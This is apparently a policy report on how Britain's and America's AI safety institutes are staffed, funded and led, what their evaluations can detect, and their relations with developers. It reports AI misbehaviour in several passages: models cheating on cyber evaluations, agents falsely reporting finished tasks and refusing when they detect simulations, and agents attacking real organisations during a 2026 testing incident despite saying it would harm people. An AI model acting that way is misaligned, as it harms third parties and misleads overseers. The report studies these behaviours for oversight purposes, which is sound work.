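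Their other measures also show a milder gap. A safety author can reach 16.9% of ethics authors within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are assigned at random. The shortest paths between the two sides rely only slightly more on a few authors than they would with random labels, with the best-connected 1% lying on 58% of them rather than 53%.

Suppose an institute starts with safety researchers and hires people they have written with. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of co-authorship links involving a safety researcher join two safety researchers. Each of those links gives both people a safety co-author, which implies that about 85% of safety researchers' co-authors are also on the safety side. If founders and recruits each recommended a former co-author at random, the chance that the next recruit came from the safety side would be about 85% in the first round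 and 75% in the second. Personal networks alone would dilute the founding community within a few rounds, while a job description that requires experience in attacking models would preserve it for much longer.

Differences in method are a further obstacle. Roytburg and Miller note that safety researchers typically attack a model to provoke failures, while ethics researchers audit systems in their social setting. Ethics researchers also object that speculative catastrophes take money and attention from people whom AI is already harming, and engineers object that calls for justice are too vague to build into a system. An institute staffed from the safety side may therefore turn down a fairness proposal because its reviewers don't know how to score it, even if the remit allows it and nobody is hostile to the subject.

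The study doesn't cover journals, where psychologists and criminologists publish much of their work, so it can't show how far those disciplines are from AI safety. They may be closer than AI ethics is. A randomised trial of whether a chatbot changes people's opinions produces an effect size and a margin of error, which people who run capability evaluations know how to interpret. This could be one reason the British institute expanded towards psychology before fairness.

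### Staff and budgets

Hiring from a second community is easier with money, and the two oldest institutes have very different amounts of it.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 100 in May 2026 | Less than a third of the British number in July 2026 |
| Annual budget | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year planned to 2029/30 | $10 million appropriated for 2026, about $15 million available |
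| Proposed or announced since | A further £120 million, October 2026 | $27 million requested for 2027 |

The British staff figure comes from The New York Times. The institute counts more than 100 technical staff and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately, so the total is probably higher. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives the ratio for American staff. If the lower British count is right, that ratio implies about thirty American staff, up from about a dozen in 2024.

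Reports on the American budget differ because some include a loan. According to the think tank IFP, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and the centre also had $10 million from the federal Technology Modernization Fund for 2025 and 2026, or about $5 million a year. Comparisons with Britain differ for much the same reason. Transformer wrote that the British institute had almost six times the American funding, which fits £66 million (about $88 million) against $15 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put the American budget at one-eighth of the British one, which fits $10 million against £60 million (about $80 million). The fiscal year and the loan period both ended in September 2026, so $10 million is probably the better guide to the centre's current funding.

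The annual British figures come from the science department, DSIT (2025), and add up to £306 million over five years. The New York Times gives £360 million in total backing, which presumably includes earlier spending. DSIT described the £60 million a year as enough "to maintain current operations", so until this autumn a new team would have had to compete with existing ones for money. *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that the government announced an extra £120 million on 23 October. That should make it easier to add new work without cutting old work, but the announcement stressed cyber and biological threats.

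The choice is harsher in America. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people if the centre bought no computing power. IFP estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the AI Action Plan assigns to it. Even the loan was meant for building evaluation tools, testing models for dual-use capabilities and helping federal agencies adopt AI safely. The centre could therefore hardly start a psychology team, even if its remit allowed one.

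### Two disputed appointments

In March 2024, four months after the American institute opened, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano. Christiano had led work at OpenAI on aligning language models with human intentions, then started a project to test frontier models from outside the companies that built them. Staff feared for the institute's objectivity because of his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives priority to humanity's long-term future. Critics of effective altruism complained that its concern with extinction drew attention away from bias, misinformation and ordinary cybersecurity.

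President Biden's 2023 executive order had assigned NIST and the institute work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended the choice of Christiano by calling him "extremely qualified" for that work. Kaushik also sympathised with the staff, because NIST's scientists were used to careful measurement and the institute was going to test for hypothetical risks.

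Christiano was an AI researcher, but the same instructions could have led to the appointment of a weapons scientist. He was probably chosen because few people outside his community had tried to test language models for dangerous abilities. A remit can name a danger without naming a discipline, and the discipline of the people hired then depends on who has already started working on that danger.

The Commerce Department appointed him the following month, according to Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*. VentureBeat's account of the revolt relies on at least two anonymous sources, so it's hard to tell how many people were involved. A similar quarrel had arisen in December 2023, when members of the House science committee from both parties criticised NIST for not announcing a competitive process for the institute's research grants. One possible recipient was RAND,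 a think tank with links to effective altruism.

The dispute over Collin Burns, in April 2026, was shorter. The Commerce Department chose Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, to direct the centre. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday because of his time at Anthropic, according to Washington Post sources quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Commerce Department told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that it had decided to go in a different direction while Burns was still settling in. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared the company a supply chain risk.

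His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Fall resigned in July after three months, though a Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. The director of NIST has run the centre since, and it still had no permanent head in November.

Both disputes show that people inside and outside these bodies treat appointments as a way to control them. The Christiano dispute was about the agenda, since his critics expected a longtermist to favour remote catastrophes over present harms. The Burns case is weaker evidence of a dispute over the agenda, because the reported objection was to his former employer and nobody seems to have complained about what he would study. The White House may simply not have wanted a recent Anthropic employee to judge the models of Anthropic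 and its rivals.

The leadership turmoil also seems to have had little effect on the centre's daily work. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that it was still testing and researching frontier models as it had under Biden. Christiano was still its head of AI safety, having outlasted both Burns and the first director, Elizabeth Kelly. So senior researchers may do more than directors to keep an agenda going, at least when directors change this quickly.

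### Where the channel breaks

Short contracts limit how much new recruits can influence an agenda. The research assistant in the Human Influence team has a six-month contract, which is long enough to help run a trial but hardly long enough to launch a new line of research. Longer-serving staff therefore continue to choose the problems. Short contracts also let managers hire for a different discipline as soon as the current contracts run out.

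Dismissals can break the cycle more abruptly. When the Trump administration was preparing cuts in February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that most of the American institute's staff were still on probation and that the cuts might end the institute. In an older institute, cutting probationary staff would remove the newest recruits, who are the most likely to come from outside the founding disciplines, and leave the original staff in place.

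Leaders can also leave for other parts of government. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information. Britain's AI Security Institute has changed leaders too. Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in May 2026. By the end of November, when they wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), de Zoete and Burnikell were its directors. Leung had become vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

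Turnover among the senior scientists has been slower. Summerfield and Christiano were both still in place in mid-2026, more than two years after they joined. It is not yet clear whether either institute's agenda would change if the people who set up its research left.

Deliberately hiring from other disciplines is the clearest break from this pattern, and only Britain has clearly tried it. Even there, some of the founding requirements apply to the new posts. Both societal teams advertise a strong preference for candidates who could pass a counter-terrorism check. The institute pays above the usual civil-service scale because it says the roles need deep expertise in "frontier AI safety, robustness and advanced AI architectures". For the research assistant, this adds between £27,850 and £37,850 to a base salary of £37,150. A psychologist who builds chatbot experiments can plausibly claim that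 expertise, but a lawyer who knows how landlords use old screening software to reject tenants would find it much harder and might have to accept about half the pay.

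## Evaluation priorities: which harms the first tests can and cannot detect

To find out whether tenant-screening software is unfair, researchers need landlords' records and information about what happened to the people they turned away. Most tests at the AI institutes need only a model and computers. An institute that begins with such tests will find some harms much easier to study than others, whatever its remit allows.

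### How testers build an evaluation

To design a capability evaluation, testers work out how someone could do damage with a model, list the skills this would take, and write tasks that require those skills. They run a model on each task, usually several times because its behaviour varies, and score the results. They then compare the scores with a threshold or with what people can do.

One threat is that a model helps a criminal break into a company's network, or carries out the whole cyberattack alone. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) splits this threat into skills such as analysing unfamiliar software and finding weaknesses in websites. In a typical task, testers hide a short piece of text, called a flag, in a practice system where the model can reach it only by exploiting a flaw. Scoring is easy because the model either produces the flag or doesn't.

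AISI measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, the institute timed experts on over a third of the tasks in its main suite and used expert estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's successes and failures to calculate a *time horizon*, the length of task, in human time, that the model completes with a given probability. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, meaning it would succeed four times in five at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

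The estimate comes from fitting a logistic curve. In a simple version, the chance that a model succeeds at a task of length *t* is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where *h* is the length at which it succeeds half the time and *b* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance to 0.8 gives a length of *h* divided by 4^(1/b). If *h* is an hour and *b* is 1, the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. If *b* is 2, it is half an hour. Testers need failures as well as successes to place the curve, since a model that solves everything gives no clue to where its limit lies.

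Short tasks test one or two skills at a time, so AISI builds simulated networks, called *cyber ranges*, to test whole attacks. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, its researchers tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. The company network, called The Last Ones, would take an expert roughly 20 hours. A model can earn a partial score for completing some of the steps.

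The last stage, comparison, involves the most judgement. AISI mostly uses human experts as its baseline, and it also checks models against the risk thresholds that AI companies set for themselves. Neither comparison shows how likely an attack is, because that also depends on who wants to carry one out and how well the victims defend themselves.

### Which harms fit this form

The first tests are well suited to detecting knowledge that could help with a biological weapon, because testers can measure it by questioning the model themselves, without anyone else using it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one on biology and one on chemistry. Experts, most of them with doctorates, averaged 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. Models passed both baselines during 2024. By the end of 2025, the best models were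 about 60% above the biology baseline, which works out to a score of roughly 61%.

The institute also tests people to measure how much a model helps a novice. In one of its studies, non-experts wrote instructions for a virology procedure. The odds of producing a feasible set were 4.7 times as high for those with frontier models as for those with only the internet. If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about one in three of the model group would have. A study like this needs volunteers and takes longer than a set of questions, but the institute can still run it before a model's release.

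Suppose a benefits office uses a model to choose which claims to check for fraud. A tester can look for discrimination by submitting the same claim under different names and seeing whether the model's advice changes. This test is useful and needs only the model, but the office may still discriminate even if the model passes.

Suppose two groups of 10,000 claimants each include 200 cheats. In past years the office checked a random 10% of the first group and a random 20% of the second, so it caught about 20 cheats in the first and 40 in the second. A model that relies on these records will find twice as much known fraud in the second group and send more inspectors there. They will catch more people, and the next records will make that group look even worse. A name-swapping test without the office's records would miss this bias. An auditor could find it by checking equal random samples of both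 groups, and interviews with people who had lost their payments would reveal how the mistakes affected them.

The form of the tests can't fully explain why the British institute's first evaluations left out bias, because model-only tests of bias were available in 2024. The institute's founding press release had also named bias among the risks. It seems more likely that the institute first chose which threats to study and then chose its methods to fit.

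The same two questions, what an investigator must observe and when, give different answers for other harms.

| Harm | What someone must observe | When | Does access before release help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | The model's answers, and how much better novices do with it | Before release | Yes, a great deal |
| Attacks on computer networks | Success against practice systems, then attacks on real ones | Mostly before release | Yes, but real networks may have defenders |
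| Political manipulation | Changes in people's opinions after they talk to the model | Before release in experiments, later in real campaigns | Partly |
| Emotional dependence | Users' moods, habits and relationships over months | Mostly after release | A little |
| Discrimination in a benefits system | The office's data, its decisions and its errors for each group | Once the office uses the system | Hardly at all |
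| Lost work | Hiring, pay and hours at employers that adopt AI | Months or years after release | Only to find out which tasks a model can do |

Early access, which companies grant voluntarily, is most valuable for testing the first two harms in the table. But the table doesn't divide neatly into catastrophic risk and societal harm. Researchers can measure political persuasion on volunteers before release, as the British institute has done. Part of the risk from cyberattacks depends on factors outside the model, such as whether a hospital has updated its software.

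AISI similarly says its societal research looks for impacts "closely coupled with capability progress" rather than more diffuse economic or environmental effects. This rule favours harms that grow as models improve, which are also the harms that testing a new model is most likely to reveal. A harm that comes mainly from old software and bad records would rank low even if it affected millions of people.

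The rule is somewhat flexible. In February 2026 the institute and the government's new Future of Work Unit published a pilot study of how much AI raises workers' productivity on common workplace tasks. But such a study is much closer to an evaluation than a study of who lost a job would be.

### Why the next test is cheaper than the first

In April 2024, the institute released Inspect, open-source software for testing models. Inspect sends prompts to a model, lets the model use tools, manages multi-turn conversations, and can have one model grade another's answers. A tester with a new idea only has to write the tasks and the scoring rules.

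The software has grown steadily since then. AISI published dozens of ready-made evaluations in November 2024 and a toolkit for running AI agents in sealed-off environments in August 2025. Inspect Scout, a tool for analysing agents' transcripts, followed, and in June 2026 the institute began to release other parts of its research software. Each addition makes the next evaluation easier to build, and outside researchers who use Inspect can pass their tests to the institute with little extra work. These are the learning and coordination effects that Sydow and colleagues described. They help a benefits audit very little, because the hard part there is getting the case files.

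Inspect, however, can be used beyond catastrophic risk, and could run a test for racial bias in hiring advice as easily as a test of chemistry. The institute has applied model testing to newer subjects, including fraud, flattery of users, and whether an AI system admits to being one when asked. Its tools probably commit it to a method of research more than to a particular list of dangers. It can easily start testing for a new harm if someone can turn that harm into prompts and scores.

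Task suites are more specialised. To provide human results for comparison, biologists had to be persuaded to sit a difficult exam and security experts had to be paid to solve timed puzzles. A tester can then compare each new model with those same results for little more than the cost of computing. By December 2025 the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems, and it did not need to recruit new biologists for each one.

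Testing may also create more work of the same kind by prompting companies to build defences that then need testing. AISI reports that its experts needed five hours to get round one model's safeguards for requests about biological misuse, but only ten minutes for other harmful requests. It attributes differences like this mainly to how much effort companies put in. The institutes have tested biology, the best-defended subject, from the beginning, but this doesn't show that AISI prompted the companies' interest in it, since AISI and the companies may have started from the same worry.

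### The length of cyber tasks

Several years of comparable scores show how fast models are improving, which a single score for one model can't show. A long series is therefore more valuable than its separate results, and stopping it or changing the method loses some of that value.

AISI's best-known series tracks the time horizon for cyber tasks. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. Its latest estimate, from February 2026, puts the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. This raises the implied yearly growth from nearly threefold to almost sixfold. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

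Other groups have found similar rates. AISI used results from METR, a non-profit that pioneered this kind of measurement, to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested ten security professionals and put the doubling time for AI's offensive cyber skills at 5.7 months since 2024. The exact rate is uncertain, but three sets of tasks give a doubling time of about half a year or less.

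To keep results comparable, the institute limits each attempt to 2.5 million *tokens*, the small chunks of text that models read and write, although it knows that this understates what the newest models can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in the summer of 2026, raised the limit to 50 million, and the horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to about 14. The higher figure seems to rest partly on extrapolation, because the institute had put the longest task in the suite at 12 hours in May.

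With the larger limit, the trend for models from the previous year was also about 60% steeper. If that means 60% more doublings in a given time, a doubling time of eight months would become five. The measured speed of progress therefore depends partly on the limit the testers chose. AISI now tests models at several limits, so it can continue the old comparison and also see what models can do beyond the old limit.

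Even with the old limit, the series is nearing the top of the range it can measure. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved all six of the tasks that take experts more than eight hours, every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. With almost no failures on the longest tasks, the data don't constrain the logistic curve well. The institute also reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a solved task doesn't always show the skill the tester meant to measure.

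When its tests became too easy, AISI built harder ones rather than treating the question as answered and moving its staff elsewhere. Its newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted weaknesses. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), AISI reported that both of these OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. In the same month, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned all organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress like this changes the risks they face.

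GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The result is impressive, but the test conditions made the task easier. The testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. It is therefore better evidence of what the model can do than of what a criminal could do with the public version.

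Between the old ranges and this one, the institute had to pause its riskiest cyber evaluations. On 28 July 2026 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Staff had run one cyber challenge 122 times with access to the live internet, and in 10 of those runs an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Several teams then worked on tighter internet controls and live monitoring, and by 1 October the institute could resume most testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

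This effort fits the idea that an institute protects the lines of work it has already funded. But the Zero Energy result suggests that the danger is also growing, which would be reason enough to keep measuring it.

### Tests of self-replication

The second series concerns loss of control. An AI system that could copy itself to other computers, and pay for them, might be very hard to switch off. AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations from 2025, divides this threat into four abilities: getting hold of the system's own *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining money or computing power, installing a working copy on a new machine, and keeping that copy running.

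In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations. By the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The rise is steep, but these are averages over simplified pieces of the job. The top scores in the four areas, in the third quarter of 2025, were 80% for obtaining weights, 84% for obtaining computing power, 46% for installing a copy and 70% for keeping it running. Suppose one model had all four scores and had to pass one task of each kind in a row, with independent chances. It would get through about 22% of the time:

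0.80 × 0.84 × 0.46 × 0.70 ≈ 0.22.

The real chance could be much lower, because real banks and cloud companies are harder to deal with than simulated ones. It could also be higher if the system could try again after a failure. AISI claims only that a model that fails these tasks probably can't replicate by itself. Even a failure can mislead, because in the first round of tests some models identified the environment as a simulation and refused to continue, and others reported that they had finished when they had done nothing.

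A newer experiment comes closer to testing the full process of self-replication. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had models break into vulnerable machines and install a working copy of an AI system, which could then attack the next machine. Anthropic's Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts and its successor Opus 4.6 in 81%. But the Anthropic models installed the weights of Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download, so they skipped the step of extracting their own. Because the task is different, the 81% can't be compared with earlier RepliBench results. Measuring how much changed after the summer of 2025 would require running RepliBench again.

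Specialists still disagree about how near the danger is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, compared two 2025 studies of replication by AI models, including the RepliBench paper, and found that they supported opposite conclusions. Neither had shown a model replicating over a sustained period against realistic obstacles. The review called the gap between performing the component tasks and completing the whole process "substantial".

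### Testing a model without its surroundings

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, made the general case against relying on tests of this kind. Its *Under the radar?* (2024) draws on a literature review and interviews with 16 experts from AI companies, testing firms, universities and civil society, conducted between January and April 2024. It concludes that a model's safety "cannot be tested in a vacuum" because it also depends on who uses the model, its interface, which tools it can reach and how it affects the people around it.

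Part of the argument is that a test before release can describe a system that some users will never use, because companies that build products on a model often train it further. Even a small change can weaken the model's safety features in ways that nobody predicted. Another part is that the people whom AI systems affect had little say in designing the tests, and that existing evaluations seemed to suit companies' needs or academics' curiosity better than the public interest.

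The researchers also noted that people use the word "evaluation" narrowly to mean testing the model and its outputs, or broadly to include studying a system in use and its effects on users or society. A remit that tells an institute to "evaluate" advanced AI could support either kind of work. The narrow reading comes more naturally to an institute that already has Inspect and a set of scored tasks.

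Defenders of early testing reply that some harms, such as an engineered epidemic, are so serious that tests should show whether models can help cause them before they happen. The British government took this position when the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its trends report. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in the institute's tests, but that tracking the early signs had become essential. AISI describes its role as finding risks before they reach the public.

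The speed of progress strengthens this reply. Suppose researchers spend two years carefully studying how criminals use current models. If the cyber horizon kept doubling every 4.7 months, the newest models at the end of the study would handle tasks about 34 times as long as those at the start. The findings would be sound but badly out of date. Results from a test that takes a few weeks would be much less out of date when it ended.

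But the reply justifies testing early for dangers that haven't happened yet, and the Ada Lovelace Institute doesn't object to that. It thinks laboratory tests are valuable and wants institutes to pair them with studies of particular uses. It ranks exploration, such as gathering evidence on which risks deserve priority, as the most workable use of current evaluations, ahead of deciding whether a model may go on sale. Early warning is close to exploration. The disagreement is about how to divide a limited budget, and the argument from early warning has little bearing on harms that are already visible. If a benefits office is stopping the wrong people's payments today, delaying action to improve forecasts also does harm.

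The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes developing tests for specific uses, suited to the needs of the regulators who oversee those uses, and giving those regulators new powers to investigate. An AI institute could help by lending its engineers and software. For the benefits office, it would also need claimants' files and the right to follow up a random sample of them, and no AI company can grant either one.

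## Credibility: whose trust a narrow remit wins and whose it loses

A developer can give an institute access to a model before releasing it to the public. British law doesn't require this, so the British institute gets such access only while developers trust it. It also needs intelligence agencies to share what they know, other governments to cooperate, and the public to believe its results. These groups want different things, and a remit that reassures one can put off another.

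### Four dimensions of reputation

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, wrote the best-known account of how public agencies gain a reputation and what they can do with it. His main case is the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides which medicines companies may sell. *Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2012) defines an organisation's reputation as a set of beliefs about its capacities, intentions, history and mission, held by a network of audiences. A new body's founding remit is usually the first public information about its intentions, and people read it before there are any results to judge.

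Carpenter separates four dimensions.

- *Performance.* Does the agency achieve what it is for? For an AI institute, this could mean finding a dangerous ability early enough for the developer to do something about it.
- *Morality.* Are its aims decent, and does it protect the people it ought to protect?
- *Procedure.* Does it follow fair and lawful rules? An institute that tested one company harshly and a rival gently would fail here, even if every result was correct.
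- *Technical skill.* Do its staff have the knowledge and methods that the job requires?

Different audiences judge an agency by different standards. A drug company may care most about whether the FDA follows its own rules, while a patients' group may care most about whether officials take illness seriously. An agency can rarely satisfy every audience on every standard, so it has to choose among them. Carpenter advises anyone explaining a regulator's behaviour to look at the regulator's audiences and the threats it faces.

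The FDA also has legal powers, so a company that distrusts it must still submit its drugs. An AI institute without such powers has little to rely on except its reputation, so its audiences should have more influence over what it studies. The table applies the theory to four of these audiences. The last two columns are inferred from each group's interests, not from surveys.

| Audience | What it can give or withhold | What it probably judges most | Likely effect of a narrow security remit |
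|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Unreleased models and technical help | Technical skill, and procedure, especially confidentiality | More trust, because they can predict what the tests will look for |
| Security agencies | Secret intelligence and experts on weapons | Technical skill and performance | More trust, because the institute works on their problems |
| Rights and consumer groups | Contact with people whom AI has harmed, and public support | Morality and procedure | Less trust, because the remit leaves out many of the harms they work on |
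| Other governments | Joint tests, and consent for their companies to share models | Performance, and whose interests the institute serves | Mixed |

A narrow remit has a mixed effect on other governments' trust. It makes joint testing easier, because governments agree more readily that terrorists shouldn't have biological weapons than on which speech is biased. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Britain has often helped other countries set up similar bodies, and that several of these use its Inspect software. But the closer an institute's work comes to national security, the more reason a foreign government has to guard its own companies' models.

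A reputation can also keep an agenda from changing. If an agency's audiences value its work, politicians who interfere with it face opposition. Developers and security agencies have good reason to defend tests for cyberattacks, but little reason to defend a study of biased hiring software.

### What each side gets from voluntary testing

A developer that lends an unreleased model wants the institute to be skilled. Government testers may find faults that the company's own staff missed while there is still time to fix them, and they may know things about weapons that no company is allowed to know. The developer also needs the institute to be discreet, because the model is a trade secret and a detailed account of how to get round its safeguards would help criminals.

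A narrow remit can also make an institute easier for a developer to trust. If the institute studies only weapons and cyberattacks, the developer can be fairly sure that any bad news will concern a problem it would want to fix anyway. The two want much the same thing on biological weapons, because no AI company relies on terrorists for revenue. Their interests are further apart on emotional dependence, since a user who can't stop talking to a chatbot may also be a loyal subscriber.

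The institute gets to look at a model before anyone can misuse it. The developer can tell customers and ministers that government experts have examined its product, and its cooperation may make tougher rules less likely, as Araujo and colleagues suspected.

A wider scope could lead a developer to stop lending its models to the institute. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer values a round of testing at 10 and rates the drawbacks (staff time, delay and the risk of leaks) at 8. It lends the model. The institute then adds a study of emotional dependence, and the developer expects bad publicity and lost subscriptions, which it rates at another 6. The drawbacks now total 14, so the developer refuses, unless refusing would bring public criticism or tougher regulation that harms it by more than 4.

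An institute can keep its access to companies by producing findings they can tolerate or by making itself hard to refuse. A narrow remit helps with the first. An institute is hard to refuse when legislators and the public trust it and would want to know why a company had turned it away. To earn that trust, it probably needs the support of rights and consumer groups, which a narrow remit puts off.

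### Findings that embarrass a developer

The closest thing to a test of this exchange is the July 2026 incident in the British institute's cyber evaluations, which the institute disclosed on 4 August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of 43 runs.

The company and the institute each published an investigation on 23 October. The institute's report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), concerns a run in which the model attempted a supply-chain attack, an attack through software or services that other people rely on. The researchers recreated the test in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that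 attacking would harm real people.

Anthropic cooperated even though this is unflattering, so bad findings don't automatically end a working relationship. But the case differs from a commercial embarrassment. The institute exists to find dangerous behaviour by AI agents, and Anthropic has its own reasons for wanting to know about it. The institute also shared the blame, because it had left internet access on. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

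Four weeks after the August report, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute. Anthropic said this was because it was working with the American government on who could have the model. No public evidence connects the release to the report, though the timing could suggest retaliation.

There is much less evidence about how developers respond when an institute studies commercially awkward harms. The British institute has studied persuasion and tested whether models flatter their users, and no developer is publicly known to have withheld a model because of this work. No institute is known to have published a finding that lost a developer many customers, so nobody has seen how a developer would react to one.

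The lack of known refusals by companies also proves little, because an institute that expects a refusal may never propose the study. Neither side would then have anything to disclose, and the agenda would look as though the staff had preferred other topics. Internal proposals that managers dropped before speaking to a company would be better evidence than any list of published tests.

An institute could avoid part of the problem by studying emotional dependence in products already on sale, where most of the harm appears anyway. It wouldn't need the developer's permission, but it would still need the developer's goodwill to get early access to the next model, and the company could withhold that access in response to a study it couldn't stop. A separate body that didn't want early access would be freer to publish, but it would have to build its own tools and hire its own staff.

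### Reactions to dropping bias in February 2025

Rights groups have no models to withhold from an institute, so it can lose their trust without any immediate effect on its tests. The British government accepted that loss of trust in February 2025, when it removed bias and freedom of speech from its AI institute's focus. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* records the response.

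Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the change left unaddressed a range of harms the government had promised to tackle through this institute. He was unsure whether anyone else would now do so. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such risks could turn public opinion against AI. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations in AI development". He worried that if the government stopped looking at the data used to train models, the largest internet platforms would make decisions about that data out of public view.

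Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, defended the new focus, arguing that it would protect citizens of Britain and its allies from people who would use AI against their institutions and democratic values. He also announced a criminal misuse team that would cover chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He insisted that the institute's work "won't change".

Kyle's assurance is hard to reconcile with his department's statement that the institute would no longer focus on bias, unless the institute was already doing very little work on bias. That is plausible, since none of its four areas of testing in May 2024 measured bias. Ministers may have dropped a commitment to study bias more than any existing work on it.

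The two sides were largely judging the institute's reputation on different grounds. Kyle promised better performance against criminals and hostile states. Birtwistle was asking whom the institute protects, a moral question that better tests for cyberattacks wouldn't answer. His complaint about the earlier commitment also shows a risk of a broad founding text. If the 2023 text had covered only weapons, rights groups would probably have objected then, but ministers would have had no promise to break later.

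Two critics in a newspaper article can't show how much trust the institute lost among the wider public, and no one has published a measurement of trust before and after. The loss would matter most if the institute later wanted to study a benefits system or a hiring tool. It would need introductions to people harmed by these systems, and the organisations best placed to make those introductions are the ones that protested.

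In the same week, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign an international agreement at an AI summit in Paris. The timing might suggest that ministers also hoped a narrower institute would please Washington. If so, the narrower institute gave them little protection when American officials tightened their control over new models.

### The access dispute of September 2026

That tightening began in the spring. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let American officials test their models, and that the government had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In June the government temporarily stopped foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The same month, the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved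 partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that no American AI company had previously received such a request before a launch.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model designed for cybersecurity and the life sciences, on 1 September, and only approved American organisations could use it. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, cites the Financial Times' finding that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. OpenAI was still cooperating with the institute, which tested the company's new Astra model that same week. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic.

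British observers were more worried. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers, and *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a fear that the US government would end up as the only reviewer of frontier models.

On 24 September, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in Politico that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British institute until the American government had tested them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) identifies Politico's sources as a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. According to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*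 (2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The administration official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners got the models, and described this as existing policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

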